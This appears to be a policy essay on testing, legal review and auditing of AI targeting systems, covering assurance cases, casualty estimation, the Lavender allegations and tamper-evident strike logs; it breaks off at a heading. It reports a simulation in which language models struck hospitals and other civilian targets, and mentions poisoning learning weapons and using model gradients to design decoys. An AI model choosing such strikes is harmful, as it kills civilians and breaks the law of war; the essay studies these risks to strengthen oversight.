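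Some systems could keep learning after deployment, without waiting for engineers. In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, the researcher Ayeza Areej argues that certification means less for these systems because it applies to a particular time and set of conditions. An enemy could also feed such a weapon misleading experience to shape what it learns. The article describes recent attacks by drones that apparently had no human controller, including one that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, but it makes clear that these attacks involved autonomy, not this kind of learning.

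A weapon that changed after every mission would never complete 2,995 trials in the same version, so the performance view does not support using it. Wood assumes a system that stops learning when it enters service. The army could let the weapon collect data in the field, train a new version at base, and test that version before anyone uses it. Updates would be slower, but the test results would apply to the weapon in use.

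### Combining tests, limits and monitoring

An assurance case can bring this evidence together. A good one includes claims, the evidence for them, the assumptions behind that evidence, and what would show that a claim no longer holds. For example, the main claim might be that the launcher classifier and its officers together will approve no more than two wrong strikes per thousand vehicles, by day, in this district.

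| Supporting claim | Evidence | Limit on use | Warning sign in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier wrongly flags no more than 2 per cent of ordinary vehicles | Independent trials with local vehicles, including timber lorries | Daylight, this district and this camera | The daily number of flags rises |
| Officers miss no more than one false flag in ten | Trials with officers under realistic time limits | Three minutes for each entry | Officers approve test lorries known to carry timber |
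| The score depends on the vehicle and not on the ground | Pictures of the same vehicles on mud and tarmac, and with the background removed | Ground types in the tests | Flags cluster on one kind of road |
| Known decoys do not fool the classifier | Attempts by a separate team to deceive it | A fixed period, then a new attempt | Troops find lorries with unusual markings |

The figure of two wrong strikes in the main claim follows from the first two supporting claims. If officers start to miss two false flags in ten, the number of wrong strikes doubles, and the army has to slow the officers down, find a better classifier or stop using the system.

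A former chief AI officer of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, makes a similar case for narrow claims in The Cipher Brief. *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI* urges the Pentagon to score models statistically under mission conditions and approve them for particular uses, instead of declaring them safe for government work in general.

Monitoring can reveal when the limits no longer fit, for example by using the software described earlier that warns of unfamiliar images. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested three freely available tools of this kind on aerial images and found trade-offs between how well they detect changes and how quickly they respond. On a small drone with little computing power, a slow warning may come after the munition has dived.

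Counting flags is simpler, but it catches some failures much sooner than others. The classifier normally raises about 29 flags per thousand vehicles. If its rate of false flags doubles, the total rises to about 49, and the army should notice after about a thousand vehicles. If the classifier starts finding only five launchers in ten instead of nine, the total falls from 29 to about 25, well within the normal variation from one thousand vehicles to the next. Detecting that drop reliably would take roughly 11,000 vehicles, even if the share of launchers in the traffic stayed the same. The army would do better to have analysts regularly check a random sample of vehicles that the classifier did not flag.

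Explanation methods are most useful for deciding which tests to run. If every launcher in the training and test photographs stands on rutted ground, a classifier that recognises ruts will pass, however many photographs the testers use. If a heat map marks the ground instead of the vehicle, an engineer can move a launcher onto tarmac and check whether the classifier still recognises it. Between them, the radar studies described earlier used both steps to expose classifiers that relied on the background.

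When explanations are used to suggest what to test, a misleading one does little harm if it raises a false suspicion, since the follow-up test will show that nothing is wrong and only testing time is lost. It does more harm if it hides a real shortcut, because then nobody runs the test that would reveal it. Explanation methods can therefore add to a programme of varied tests but should not shorten it.

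### How weapons reviews use test results

Wood and Hamilton distinguish three American processes that all rely on the same evidence. A legal review, which the United States has conducted as a matter of policy since 1974, determines whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully. Senior officials separately check autonomous weapons against Directive 3000.09. Test and evaluation establishes what the weapon can do and where it fails.

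A legal reviewer has to judge whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a lawful target and limit its effects in the circumstances of its intended use. There is no fixed pass mark for accuracy, but test results make that judgment more precise. For the loitering munition, a reviewer might accept evidence that it reliably finds launchers in open desert by day, and rule out its use in the district with the sawmill. Given only an overall score of 95 per cent, the reviewer would not have known to treat the two settings differently.

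Governments have not agreed on when an update needs a new review, and France listed the review of modified weapons among the questions still open in Geneva. Hegseth's September memo on counter-drone systems addresses this for safety reviews but not for legal ones. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the services will not repeat a review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk". Retraining could alter a system's behavior without changing its hardware, purpose or ordinary code, so an official might see no material change even if the system had begun to confuse buses with launchers.

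An assurance case offers a more workable rule. The army would retest the system after every change to its parameters. Lawyers would review it again if the results fell outside the limits they had relied on, or if the army wanted to use it on a new kind of target, in a new place or with a new sensor. A routine update that stayed within those limits would need tests but no new legal opinion.

The memo's ten-day target for legal reviews shortens only the reading of test results, because the ten days start once the lawyers have the information they need. ExecutiveGov reports that officials must also use another service's or agency's existing test results to speed up approvals for commanders who face the same threat. This avoids repeating tests when conditions match, but the same threat can appear over a desert base and a city airport, and the TNO results show how much a detector's score can vary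 between settings. Vincent (2026) reported on 10 November, in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, that Hegseth had since issued a corrected version of the memo.

Wood and Hamilton propose a different way to save time, which is to place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, where they could comment on a design while engineers can still change it cheaply. Early advice could prevent expensive rework, because a review that starts only when a system is ready to deploy may find a defect that has already spread to every later version. But the proposal would not replace independent testing. An adviser who has helped design a munition may be reluctant to conclude that it is unfit. Companies would also decide whether to use the advisers, so a company that expects an unfavourable assessment could avoid requesting one.

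More changes may follow. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the Pentagon to review Directive 3000.09 every year after updating it. In June, Senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the department would reduce the risks if a revision compressed testing. On 30 September, Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare the new command for autonomous warfare. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), the project will try a way of buying equipment that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. Rapid testing could mean more trials in less time, which would help, or it could mean fewer trials.

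### The Pentagon's independent test office

If a military relies on a system's test performance, someone other than the seller and the buyer's project team must check the tests. In 1983, after scandals over faulty weapons, the US Congress gave this job to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The office has shrunk sharply since May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut staff and drop any work that the law did not require.

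GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, shows that the office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. Its land warfare section, the one most likely to oversee a system like the launcher classifier, went from 19 posts to four and then five. The office's oversight list fell from 265 weapons programmes in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. Even with fewer programmes and some posts restored, there are now nearly four programmes per post, compared with three before the cuts.

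GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". The president of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which supplied the office with analysts, also told staff in a letter obtained by CBS News that the Pentagon was terminating all of the institute's work for the office.

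The office's coverage is weakest where new software is likely to arrive. Military Times (2026) reports that in February the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast route that skips some of the usual steps in buying weapons. The armed services still run their own tests, so the other 95 or so may still be tested, but the testers belong to organisations that want the weapons soon.

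Outsiders can now check even less because the office has removed all its public reports from its website, according to Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that two Democratic members of Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, asked Hegseth in August to justify the staff cuts and the classification of previously unclassified reports. The budget request seeks to cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The United States is thus moving toward relying more on performance while reducing its capacity to measure it.

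### What would settle the question

Researchers could compare testing with explanation directly by giving the same opaque classifier to two teams with equal time and money. One team could only run tests. The other could also use heat maps, examine the network's internal features and try any other method that might reveal how it works. Each team would then state where the army may use the classifier and what error rate to expect there.

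A third group, without knowing how the classifier works, would test it in new districts and seasons and with new cameras, all within those limits, and would also try to deceive it. The researchers would count how often the error rate exceeded each team's forecast. They would also measure how much of the classifier's useful range each team had ruled out, since a team could keep errors within its forecast by forbidding nearly all use. They would then retrain the classifier and give both teams a month to revise their limits.

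If the testing team's limits held as well as those of the team using explanation methods, and allowed as much use, the army would have little reason to require explanations for that kind of system. If the explanation team kept finding shortcuts that ordinary tests had missed, the army should require explanation methods during development, even if officers never see the explanations. The comparison would have to cover many classifiers, because each classifier counts as only one trial. Even if the limits held for all of 20 classifiers, the failure rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, so allied armies would probably need to pool their results.

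## Can software judge whether civilian harm would be excessive?

Proportionality in attack requires someone to judge whether destroying a launcher would justify the deaths of the people in the houses beside it. Tests cannot settle that question, though they can show how often a classifier mistakes a timber lorry for a launcher. The army's ranking program comes close to making the judgement itself whenever it moves a target up or down the list because of the civilians nearby.

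The rule has three parts. The first, expected civilian harm, is a forecast of deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property. The second, anticipated military advantage, also begins with a forecast, such as the chance that a missile will put the launcher out of action, but someone then has to decide how much that would be worth. The third is a judgement about whether the harm would be excessive in relation to the advantage.

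Software is better placed to forecast civilian harm than to judge the military advantage of an attack or weigh the harm against it. A rocket launcher may be one of forty, out of rockets and in a district the enemy is abandoning, or it may be the last one within range of a town the enemy plans to shell tonight. The drone footage could be identical in both cases. Additional Protocol I requires the advantage to be "concrete and direct", which excludes a vague hope of demoralising the enemy, but it doesn't specify how much civilian harm a given advantage can justify.

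Even a forecast of the harm has to cover more than deaths. *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) includes foreseeable indirect effects as well as direct ones. If the blast would cut the power line to a clinic, the officer has to consider the patients too.

### The reasonable commander

Lawyers judge the officer's decision against that of a "reasonable military commander". *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) explains that this means a trained and competent commander deciding under similar conditions. An officer's sincere belief that the harm was acceptable is no defence if no competent commander would have shared it.

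The standard still leaves room for disagreement. Zurek and colleagues imagine the enemy's high command meeting in a hotel with civilians inside, or in a museum full of art. They think equally reasonable commanders might differ on whether to attack. A court reviewing the attack would ask whether the decision was within the range of reasonable ones, without substituting its own preference.

The test depends on what the commander knew or could reasonably have found out before the attack, because the rule has to guide people deciding whether to fire. An officer who checks carefully and expects two deaths may have acted lawfully even if nine people die because relatives had arrived unseen. An officer who expects twelve deaths in return for a broken launcher breaks the rule even if the houses turn out to be empty.

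Software changes what the commander knows. If the screen shows an estimate of civilian deaths, a reasonable commander takes it into account, together with whatever the army has learned about its reliability. A commander who has been warned that the estimates are poor at night can't treat a nighttime estimate as settled. If the army has never tested the software, the commander has little reason to believe its estimates.

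### From blast radius to expected deaths

Armies forecast civilian deaths through a procedure called collateral damage estimation, which is older than machine learning. Its details vary, but for the lorry it would go roughly like this:

1. Analysts confirm the target's position and mark the civilian buildings around it.
2. They pick a weapon and work out how far its blast and fragments would reach, allowing for a near miss.
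3. They estimate how many people will be in each building at the planned hour, from surveillance or from tables of typical population density.
4. They multiply the number of people in each building by the chance that someone there would die, and add up the results.
5. They try other weapons, angles and hours to see whether the total falls.

If nᵦ is the number of people in building b and dᵦ is each person's chance of dying, then

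expected deaths = Σ nᵦdᵦ

Suppose three houses stand near the lorry, each with five people inside at night and two at midday. With a large bomb, each person's chance of dying is 0.6 in the first house, 0.3 in the second and 0.1 in the third. With a small missile, the chances fall to 0.2, 0.05 and zero.

| Hour | Large bomb | Small missile |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 5.0 expected deaths | 1.25 |
| Midday | 2.0 | 0.5 |

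Feasible precautions come first, so the army has to choose the missile over the bomb if the missile is available and just as sure to destroy the launcher. It also has to wait for midday if waiting is feasible. The officer asks whether the remaining harm would be excessive only after these steps. A planner who starts by asking whether five deaths are acceptable may never look for the missile.

The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are uncertain. Rockets on the lorry might explode and destroy houses that the weapon alone would not. A population table would not show that three families are sheltering in one house. Machine-learning systems could help by counting people in drone footage or comparing many combinations of weapon and time of attack, in seconds and for hundreds of targets. But a faster estimate is no more accurate if it still omits the sheltering families.

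### A ceiling that decides who must approve

Some armed forces set a ceiling, called the non-combatant casualty value, on the estimated number of civilian casualties. The officer responsible may approve a strike if the estimate is below the ceiling, but must refer the decision to someone more senior if it is above.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites published accounts of two American thresholds for estimated civilian deaths at which strikes needed higher approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike with an estimate of 30 deaths went to the defence secretary or the president. In Afghanistan in 2008, urban strikes with an estimate of 35 reportedly required outside approval, up to the level of the defence secretary. In some operations the threshold was zero. The Pentagon had dropped the threshold from its doctrine by 2018, but Dorsey notes that Western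 allies had also used it in coalition operations.

The ceiling on expected civilian deaths is an administrative limit, and a strike can meet it and still break the law. With a ceiling of five, an officer could approve a strike expected to kill four civilians to destroy a launcher with no rockets and no crew, though that harm would almost certainly be excessive. A strike expected to kill eight would need senior approval, but it might be lawful if it stopped rockets from hitting a crowded town. A strike expected to kill one civilian would meet the ceiling but break the duty to take precautions if a feasible ten-minute wait would have spared that person. The ceiling also excludes civilians who lose a limb or a home.

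Ceilings have the sensible purpose of sending difficult cases to people with more experience, more time and better legal advice. Dorsey is concerned that officers can anchor on a fixed number, adjusting their judgement around it instead of starting from the case in front of them. An officer who reads "estimate 4, ceiling 5" may feel that the system has already answered the legal question.

### A figure the officer cannot check

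The launcher now moves into a workshop. Software estimates an 80 per cent chance that nobody else is in the building and a 20 per cent chance that 12 civilians are. A strike would kill everyone inside, so

expected deaths = 0.20 × 12 = 2.4

This is below the ceiling of five, so the officer may approve the strike alone. If the true chance that the building is empty is only 50 per cent, expected deaths are 0.50 × 12 = 6, and the decision should have gone to a superior. Expected deaths exceed five when the chance of an empty building falls below about 58 per cent. The officer can repeat the multiplication but cannot tell from the screen whether 80 per cent is right.

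The figure may be misleading even if the software is accurate on average. Two thirds of the workshops it rates at 80 per cent might be daytime cases, of which 95 per cent are empty. The other third might be night-time cases, of which only half are empty, because families sleep in the rest. Overall, 80 per cent are empty, so a test of all the cases together would not reveal the problem. An officer planning a night strike would still expect 2.4 deaths when the right figure was 6.

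An average of 2.4 deaths also hides the fact that the strike will kill either 12 people or nobody. A commander might reasonably treat a one-in-five chance of 12 deaths differently from near certainty of two or three. The treaty refers to harm that an attack "may be expected to cause", without specifying an average. The screen would be more useful if it showed both outcomes and their probabilities, because the officer could then see that another hour of surveillance might rule out the worse one.

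Over 50 such strikes, an army relying on the software would expect 120 civilian deaths, but it should expect 300 if each building really had a 50 per cent chance of being empty.

### Lavender and the reported ceiling of 20

The best-known allegation about software and casualty ceilings concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli army was using a system called Lavender to generate lists of people to attack. Dorsey quotes an operator interviewed by the magazine, who said the army could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two with 20 civilian deaths as collateral damage, "even without special permission". The operator also said that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist".

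Marijan noted that Israel denies using AI to select targets without human involvement. Outsiders cannot verify how often the software named the wrong person or how long officers spent on each name. The ceiling has some support from a December 2024 New York Times investigation, cited by Dorsey, which reported that Israel had loosened its rules for bombing Hamas fighters and that many more civilians had died as a result. That report concerns the rules people set and does not establish how Lavender worked.

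If the operator's account is accurate, the main legal fault lies in how people used the ceiling. A strike below the ceiling of 20 could be lawful, but somebody still had to compare the harm with the military advantage in each case. Killing a commander who is about to order an attack brings a much greater advantage than killing a recruit who guards a car park, and a single ceiling for everyone who wore a uniform does not account for that difference.

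Mistaken names make this worse, because killing a person who is not a fighter brings no military advantage. If an army attacked everyone on a hypothetical list of 1,000 names, one in twenty of them wrong, and each attack killed 20 bystanders, the 50 mistaken attacks alone would kill 1,000 bystanders and the 50 people wrongly named. A proportionality check that assumed the names were correct would not detect any of these mistakes.

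### Writing the rule as a formula

Zurek and colleagues propose a framework for an autonomous device that would carry out the legal tests itself as well as estimate harm. The framework follows the six stages NATO planners use to choose targets, from setting goals to assessing the results, and gives each legal test its own module with defined inputs and outputs. A commander could delegate one test to the device and keep the others, or use the proportionality module only for advice. The commander remains legally responsible either way.

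The framework needs numbers for things that commanders usually describe in words. It scores each possible attack on two main values, civilian welfare and military advantage. The military advantage score combines narrower scores, such as those for ground gained and disruption of enemy activity. Since nobody knows an attack's results in advance, the device uses expected scores.

With IH for incidental harm to civilians and MA for military advantage, the three main tests in simplified form are:

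- If two targets offer similar MA, choose the one with lower IH.
- Reject an attack as excessive if IH / MA is greater than a limit p.
- Among the attacks that remain, choose the one with the highest MA / IH.

The device must also meet minimum scores for its goals. Without these minimums, an attack that harmed nobody and achieved almost nothing would rank first on the third test.

In the workshop case, the second test would give the officer a result, but the commander would still have to choose the score for military advantage and the value of p. If the launcher scores 6, expected harm is 2.4 and p is 0.5, the ratio is 0.4 and the attack passes. If the building has only a 50 per cent chance of being empty, the ratio rises to 1 and the attack fails. It also fails if the commander scores the launcher at 4 instead of 6, or sets p at 0.3.

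Unlike with a learned network, an investigator could see exactly which of these numbers determined the result. Zurek and colleagues therefore want explicit rules for the legal tests, but would allow less transparent methods for tasks such as recognising vehicles. This fits the earlier argument by two of them, Kwik and Van Engers, that armed forces may not rely on fully opaque AI. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, by Kwik, Zurek and Van Engers, likewise describes a hybrid of data-driven and rule-based software.

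A formula would also treat like cases alike, whereas a commander might judge more harshly at the end of a long shift or after the death of a friend. But the formula's answers would be only as good as p. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that commanders cannot explain in detail how much weight they give to each extra waiter injured or enemy adjutant killed, and that commanders' preferences vary with culture and circumstances. They suggest that researchers might discover the weights from many different cases.

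### The case against delegation

Dorsey rejects the idea that arithmetic can settle proportionality in advance. She accepts that decision-support systems can improve commanders' awareness and help prevent violations, but she objects to treating a moral and legal judgement as a technical problem. She thinks the judgement is meant to be difficult because lives depend on it. She also thinks a commander who repeatedly follows a program's recommendations may gradually lose the ability to make that judgement.

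Other legal critics object that a model trained on past strikes would rate a new strike by its resemblance to those in the data, whereas the law requires someone to judge each attack on its own circumstances. More data may not solve this, since the decisive fact could be new, such as a ceasefire due to begin in an hour. Critics also argue that the judgement involves valuing human life, which a program cannot do because, unlike a person, it cannot suffer or die.

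Training data is a more practical problem. To learn what "excessive" means, a model would need many past strikes with correct labels, but courts have ruled on very few. Most labels would have to come from the army's own approvals, so the model would learn what that army tends to approve. Dorsey quotes an ICRC warning that algorithms trained on overly permissive rules would bring death and destruction to civilians faster and on a larger scale.

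These objections are more damaging to a learned model that labels an attack "proportionate" than to an explicit formula. People choose the formula's weights and limit, so the value judgement is still human, but they make it earlier, when they know less about the attack. A related proposal for autonomous weapons has the same problem, because commanders would decide in advance how much civilian harm each type of enemy equipment could justify. For example, they might set a loitering munition's limit at one expected civilian death for an attack on a rocket launcher. If the enemy had run out of rockets by the time the munition found a launcher, destroying it might no longer justify that harm.

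Limits set in advance are easier to defend where they only make the weapon more cautious. The munition could be programmed not to attack if it detected any civilian nearby, so the software would not have to judge whether civilian harm would be excessive. It could still fail to detect someone, but testers can measure how often that happens. The army would also have to forgo strikes on some launchers that a human commander might lawfully have attacked.

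### Knowing the rule and choosing the targets

Language models can state the rule well. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Claude, GPT and Gemini models wrote the questions from the documents, and the researchers checked them by hand. Versions of all three were among the models tested, and each answered questions that its own family had written. The models' average scores ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 per cent, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing among three options.

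One of the questions behind these scores describes an attack likely to kill 15 civilians, with a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm would not be excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can earn credit for this answer without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive, which is the judgment a commander finds hard.

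To test what models choose to do, Drinkall ran 90 simulated air conflicts. Each of three models played 30 of them, 10 in each of three regional settings. In every conflict, the same model controlled six invented nations, and each nation chose three actions per turn from a list of 30, for 14 turns. The list included diplomacy, cyber operations and strikes on 15 targets: five military, five civilian (such as a hospital or a refugee camp) and five "dual-use" (such as a bridge or a power station).

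Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a fixed number of assumed deaths, based on the average of three real attacks. A bridge counted as 5 deaths, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210.

| Result | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with at least one strike on a civilian target | About 1 in 3 | About 1 in 6 | About 2 in 3 |
| Strikes on civilian targets per conflict (95% confidence interval) | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) |
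| Strikes on dual-use targets per conflict | 16.8 | 14.8 | 17.4 |
| Assumed deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 13.4 | 12.5 | 24.9 |
| The same, turns 10–14 | 22.0 | 23.3 | 37.4 |

The only statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes was between Llama and Gemini. The rise in assumed deaths over time was significant for all three models, so a test of only the opening turns would have made each look safer.

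GPT-4o also took the test by Johns and colleagues and scored 95.4 per cent, the joint highest average. The two experiments used different prompts and tasks, so they don't prove that the model knowingly ignored the law. But they suggest that an army should not accept a high score on legal questions as evidence of how a model will choose targets.

Drinkall's results show less about proportionality than about other rules. Deliberately attacking a working hospital is unlawful however great the military advantage, so the strikes on civilian targets concern the duty to distinguish civilian from military objects. A dual-use bridge can be a lawful target, but the simulation does not measure the military advantage of destroying it, so it cannot show whether the deaths would be excessive. The average number of deaths per strike can also hide a single very deadly one. For example, twenty strikes on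 bridges and one on a residential city average about 15 deaths each, although the city strike alone counts as 221 deaths.

The set-up may have encouraged violence, since half the available actions were strikes. Drinkall acknowledges this, and warns that his casualty figures are useful only for comparing models. He tested no human players, so the results don't show whether officers would have done better. Developers have since replaced all three models with newer ones. An army could still use the method to test a model it was thinking of buying, and have human officers play the same scenario for comparison.

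### A simulated human and AI team

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) models a planner and an AI system assessing proportionality together. In the hypothetical operation, a cyber attack would disable a coastal city's air defences for 60 minutes but might also disrupt hospital data links and shipping control. Six quantities change as the simulation runs: the planner's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared situational awareness, the planner's trust, the AI's authority and the planner's mental workload.

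Equations link these quantities. The AI's authority U, for example, rises with trust T and shared awareness S and falls with uncertainty σ about the surroundings:

rate of change of U = 0.45T + 0.35S − 0.25σ

At the start, T is 0.40, S is 0.25 and σ is 0.35, so authority begins to rise at a rate of 0.18. For the first half hour, the planner and the AI learn from each other and the proportionality score stays slightly above zero. Trust then collapses, the AI loses its authority and the score turns negative. Overall, the score is positive for only 44 per cent of the planning period. Maathuis and Cools conclude that the team would have to delay, abandon or redesign the attack.

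The simulation involved no human planners, and its designers chose the starting values and the equations, so the figure of 44 per cent describes the model's behaviour, not that of real teams. Its legal meaning is also doubtful. Military advantage in the simulation falls partly because the AI has less authority, but disabling an air-defence network is worth the same to the pilots however much the planner trusts the software. The legal test also depends on what a reasonable commander would expect when deciding to attack, not on the share of planning time during which a score was positive.

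The simulation could still help designers find unstable arrangements, such as one in which a small loss of trust makes the planner discard good information along with bad. They would then have to check whether the same thing happens with real planners.

### Dividing the work, and testing the division

Present evidence supports using software for the measurable parts of the judgement and leaving the comparison to a person.

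| Part | What software can supply | What the commander has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Counts of people, blast estimates and the range of possible deaths | Whether the estimate fits this place and hour, and what it leaves out |
| Precautions | A comparison of weapons, angles and times | Whether waiting or changing weapons is feasible |
| Military advantage | The chance of hitting the target and a record of its recent activity | What its loss would contribute to the operation |
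| Excessiveness | Similar past cases, or a warning that the attack exceeds a set limit | Whether the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage |

An army can test the software's estimates without attacking anyone. Observers could watch workshops that the software rated 80 per cent likely to be empty at night, then establish who was inside. If only half of such workshops were empty, observers would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of finding at least 16 empty in a sample of 20, so a large error would soon show. They would need to check about 140 workshops to tell a true rate of 70 per cent from the estimated 80 per cent. The army would have to repeat the test in each district and season, and again after any event that changed where people slept.

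Researchers could also test Dorsey's warning about anchors by giving three groups of experienced commanders case files that are identical except for the estimated deaths. One group would see an estimate of 2.4, another would see 6 and the third would see none. All three would later receive the same reliable evidence that the right figure was 6. If the first group still approved more strikes than the others, the early estimate had distorted their judgement, and the army should withhold such figures until it has checked them.

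Whether software can learn the comparison itself depends on how far competent people agree about it. Panels of commanders and military lawyers from several countries could measure this agreement by judging a few hundred cases independently. If they split 60 to 40 on a typical case, two randomly chosen members would agree only 52 per cent of the time, and a program that always gave the majority's answer would match a given member 60 per cent of the time. The program could learn little except which side was larger. If the split was usually 95 to 5, a program that matched the majority on new cases could provide a useful second opinion, particularly when its answer differed from that of an officer about to approve a strike.

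High agreement would not prove the majority right, since commanders with similar training may overlook the same things. It also would not show that an army may lawfully let a program decide. Article 57 places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and Drinkall notes that the law of war addresses only human beings. Governments that want to allow or forbid delegation would have to say so in a treaty or in their own rules.

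## Can a secret system be audited, and by whom?

If the officer approves the strike on the lorry and a family in one of the houses dies, someone outside the officer's unit has to find out whether the software, the data or the officer was at fault. Almost everything this person needs is secret. The army does not want the enemy to learn how its classifier fails, the contractor does not want competitors to learn how it works, and neither gains by publishing its own mistakes.

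### The record of one strike

Poor records defeat many audits before secrecy becomes a problem. Verma and colleagues list missing system logs and incomplete documentation among the main obstacles to auditing civilian AI, and note that fast-moving developers often regard documentation as optional. An army has to decide what to log before the strike, because nobody can reconstruct months later what an officer's screen showed for forty seconds. For the lorry, an auditor would need roughly this:

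| Entry | What the army saves | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | The original drone footage, with camera, height and time | Whether a careful person would have seen logs |
| Data sources | The intercepts, maps and building records as they stood that morning, with the date of each | Whether any of them was out of date |
| Model and settings | The exact version of both programs and the threshold for a flag | Whether the army had tested and approved that version |
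| Output | The score of 0.91, the lorry's rank and the rest of the list | Whether the same inputs give the same result again |
| Screen | A copy of what the officer saw, including any warnings | Whether the officer knew about timber lorries |
| People | Who changed a setting, edited the entry, or approved or refused the strike | Who made each decision |
| Times | The moment of each step | Whether anyone had time to look |
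| Result | The weapon, the damage and the people later found dead | Whether the forecast of harm was right |

In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose a similar log that would also include the instructions staff typed into a language model. Their argument for the design is conceptual, and they have not tested it.

The army should keep a copy of the screen the officer saw, which is easy to leave out of the record. The army's files might contain a warning that the classifier confuses launchers with timber lorries, but if the officer had to open two menus to find it, the officer probably never read it. The army should also log the strikes that officers refuse. Without that log, an auditor cannot calculate how often officers reject flags, which is one of the few signs that they are still checking them.

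A day's log would fit on a memory card, since a minute of video for each of 200 entries might come to 20 gigabytes. Preserving the log is harder for the loitering munition, because the strike destroys any copy on board. The munition would have to transmit the log before it dives, and the enemy may be jamming its radio.

### Logs that reveal tampering

After a bad strike, somebody may want to change the log. Engineers can make such changes visible with a hash function H, which turns any file into a short number. If anyone alters a single character of the file, the number comes out completely different. Each new entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it:

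hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ)

The symbol ‖ means that the computer joins the two pieces before hashing them. Suppose entry 40 records that the officer looked at the lorry for 12 seconds, and someone later changes this to three minutes. The hash of entry 40 and every hash after it will change.

A person who controls the whole log could alter a record and recalculate all the later hashes. The army should therefore send the latest hash every evening to someone outside the chain of command, who can later compare it with the log. If the army adds a long random number to each record, the hash does not reveal what is in the log, so the army could give it to a foreign government or print it in a newspaper. Without the random number, someone could guess the contents of a short record, hash the guess and see whether it matches.

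A chain of hashes protects log entries only from later changes. If the officer's unit enters a false time on the morning of the strike, the entry still has a valid hash. If the unit never logs the strike, the chain shows no gap. The auditor therefore also has to compare the log with evidence the unit does not control, such as the number of missiles that left the store.

*Law at the Speed of AI*, by Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), goes further by proposing an independent registry that would tie each AI system to a named legal person and attach machine-readable legal terms to it. This could help an auditor find out who is responsible for the ranking program. The proposal still needs practical testing, and its designers list military use among its limits.

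### Running the morning again

With a good log, an auditor can replay the strike by running the saved footage through the same version of the classifier. The score should be 0.91 again, apart from tiny rounding differences. If the replay gives 0.40, something in the log is wrong or missing. The auditor can also alter the footage, for example by erasing the wheel ruts, to see whether the score falls.

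Replay fails if the army has kept only the latest version. Suppose the engineers respond to the disaster by retraining the classifier on timber lorries, and the new version scores the same footage at 0.35. An auditor who did not notice the update might conclude that the officer had ignored a low score. An army that holds the parameters can easily keep every version it has used, because a network with 50 million parameters takes up about 200 megabytes. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the army may have no copy, and the supplier may retire the old version. Wei and Shu recommend contracts that let the army keep a version fixed and return to an earlier one.

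Language models cause a different problem, because they usually choose each word partly at random. Engineers can switch this off, but the processors may still add numbers in a different order each time, and a small rounding difference can occasionally change a word. Suppose the model in the ranking program wrongly claims, in one run out of 50, that an intercept places a launcher crew in the lorry. An auditor who replays the morning 100 times has a 13 per cent chance of never seeing the false claim:

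0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would take 149 runs. Even then, the auditor would know only that the model sometimes makes the claim, and would still need the saved text to find out what the officer read that morning.

### Queries, parameters and design papers

An auditor who can only send pictures to the classifier and read the scores can still learn how often it is wrong in the district, how badly it does at dusk and whether it scores the same lorry higher on mud than on tarmac. This would take a few thousand well-chosen pictures. But the auditor has to trust that the contractor has connected the version the army uses, and may never find the one pattern of tape that makes the classifier miss a launcher.

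Access to the parameters removes the first doubt, because the auditor can hash the file and compare the result with the log. It also makes the search for weaknesses much faster. An auditor limited to queries would have to change one pixel at a time to measure how each affects the score, which takes a million queries for a picture of 1,000 by 1,000. With the parameters, the auditor can compute all of these effects at once from the gradient. This access helps an auditor most, but it is also the most dangerous to lose, because an enemy with a stolen copy could use the gradient to design better decoys.

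Training data and design documents can help explain where a fault came from. They might show that every launcher in the training photographs stood on rutted ground, that labellers had marked some timber lorries as launchers, or that the engineers knew the system made errors at dusk and shipped it anyway. They cannot prove what the network learned, so the auditor still has to test it. Verma and colleagues add that outside audits may include interviews. Officers on the night shift may know that everyone approves the top five entries without looking, which no file would record.

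### Six possible auditors

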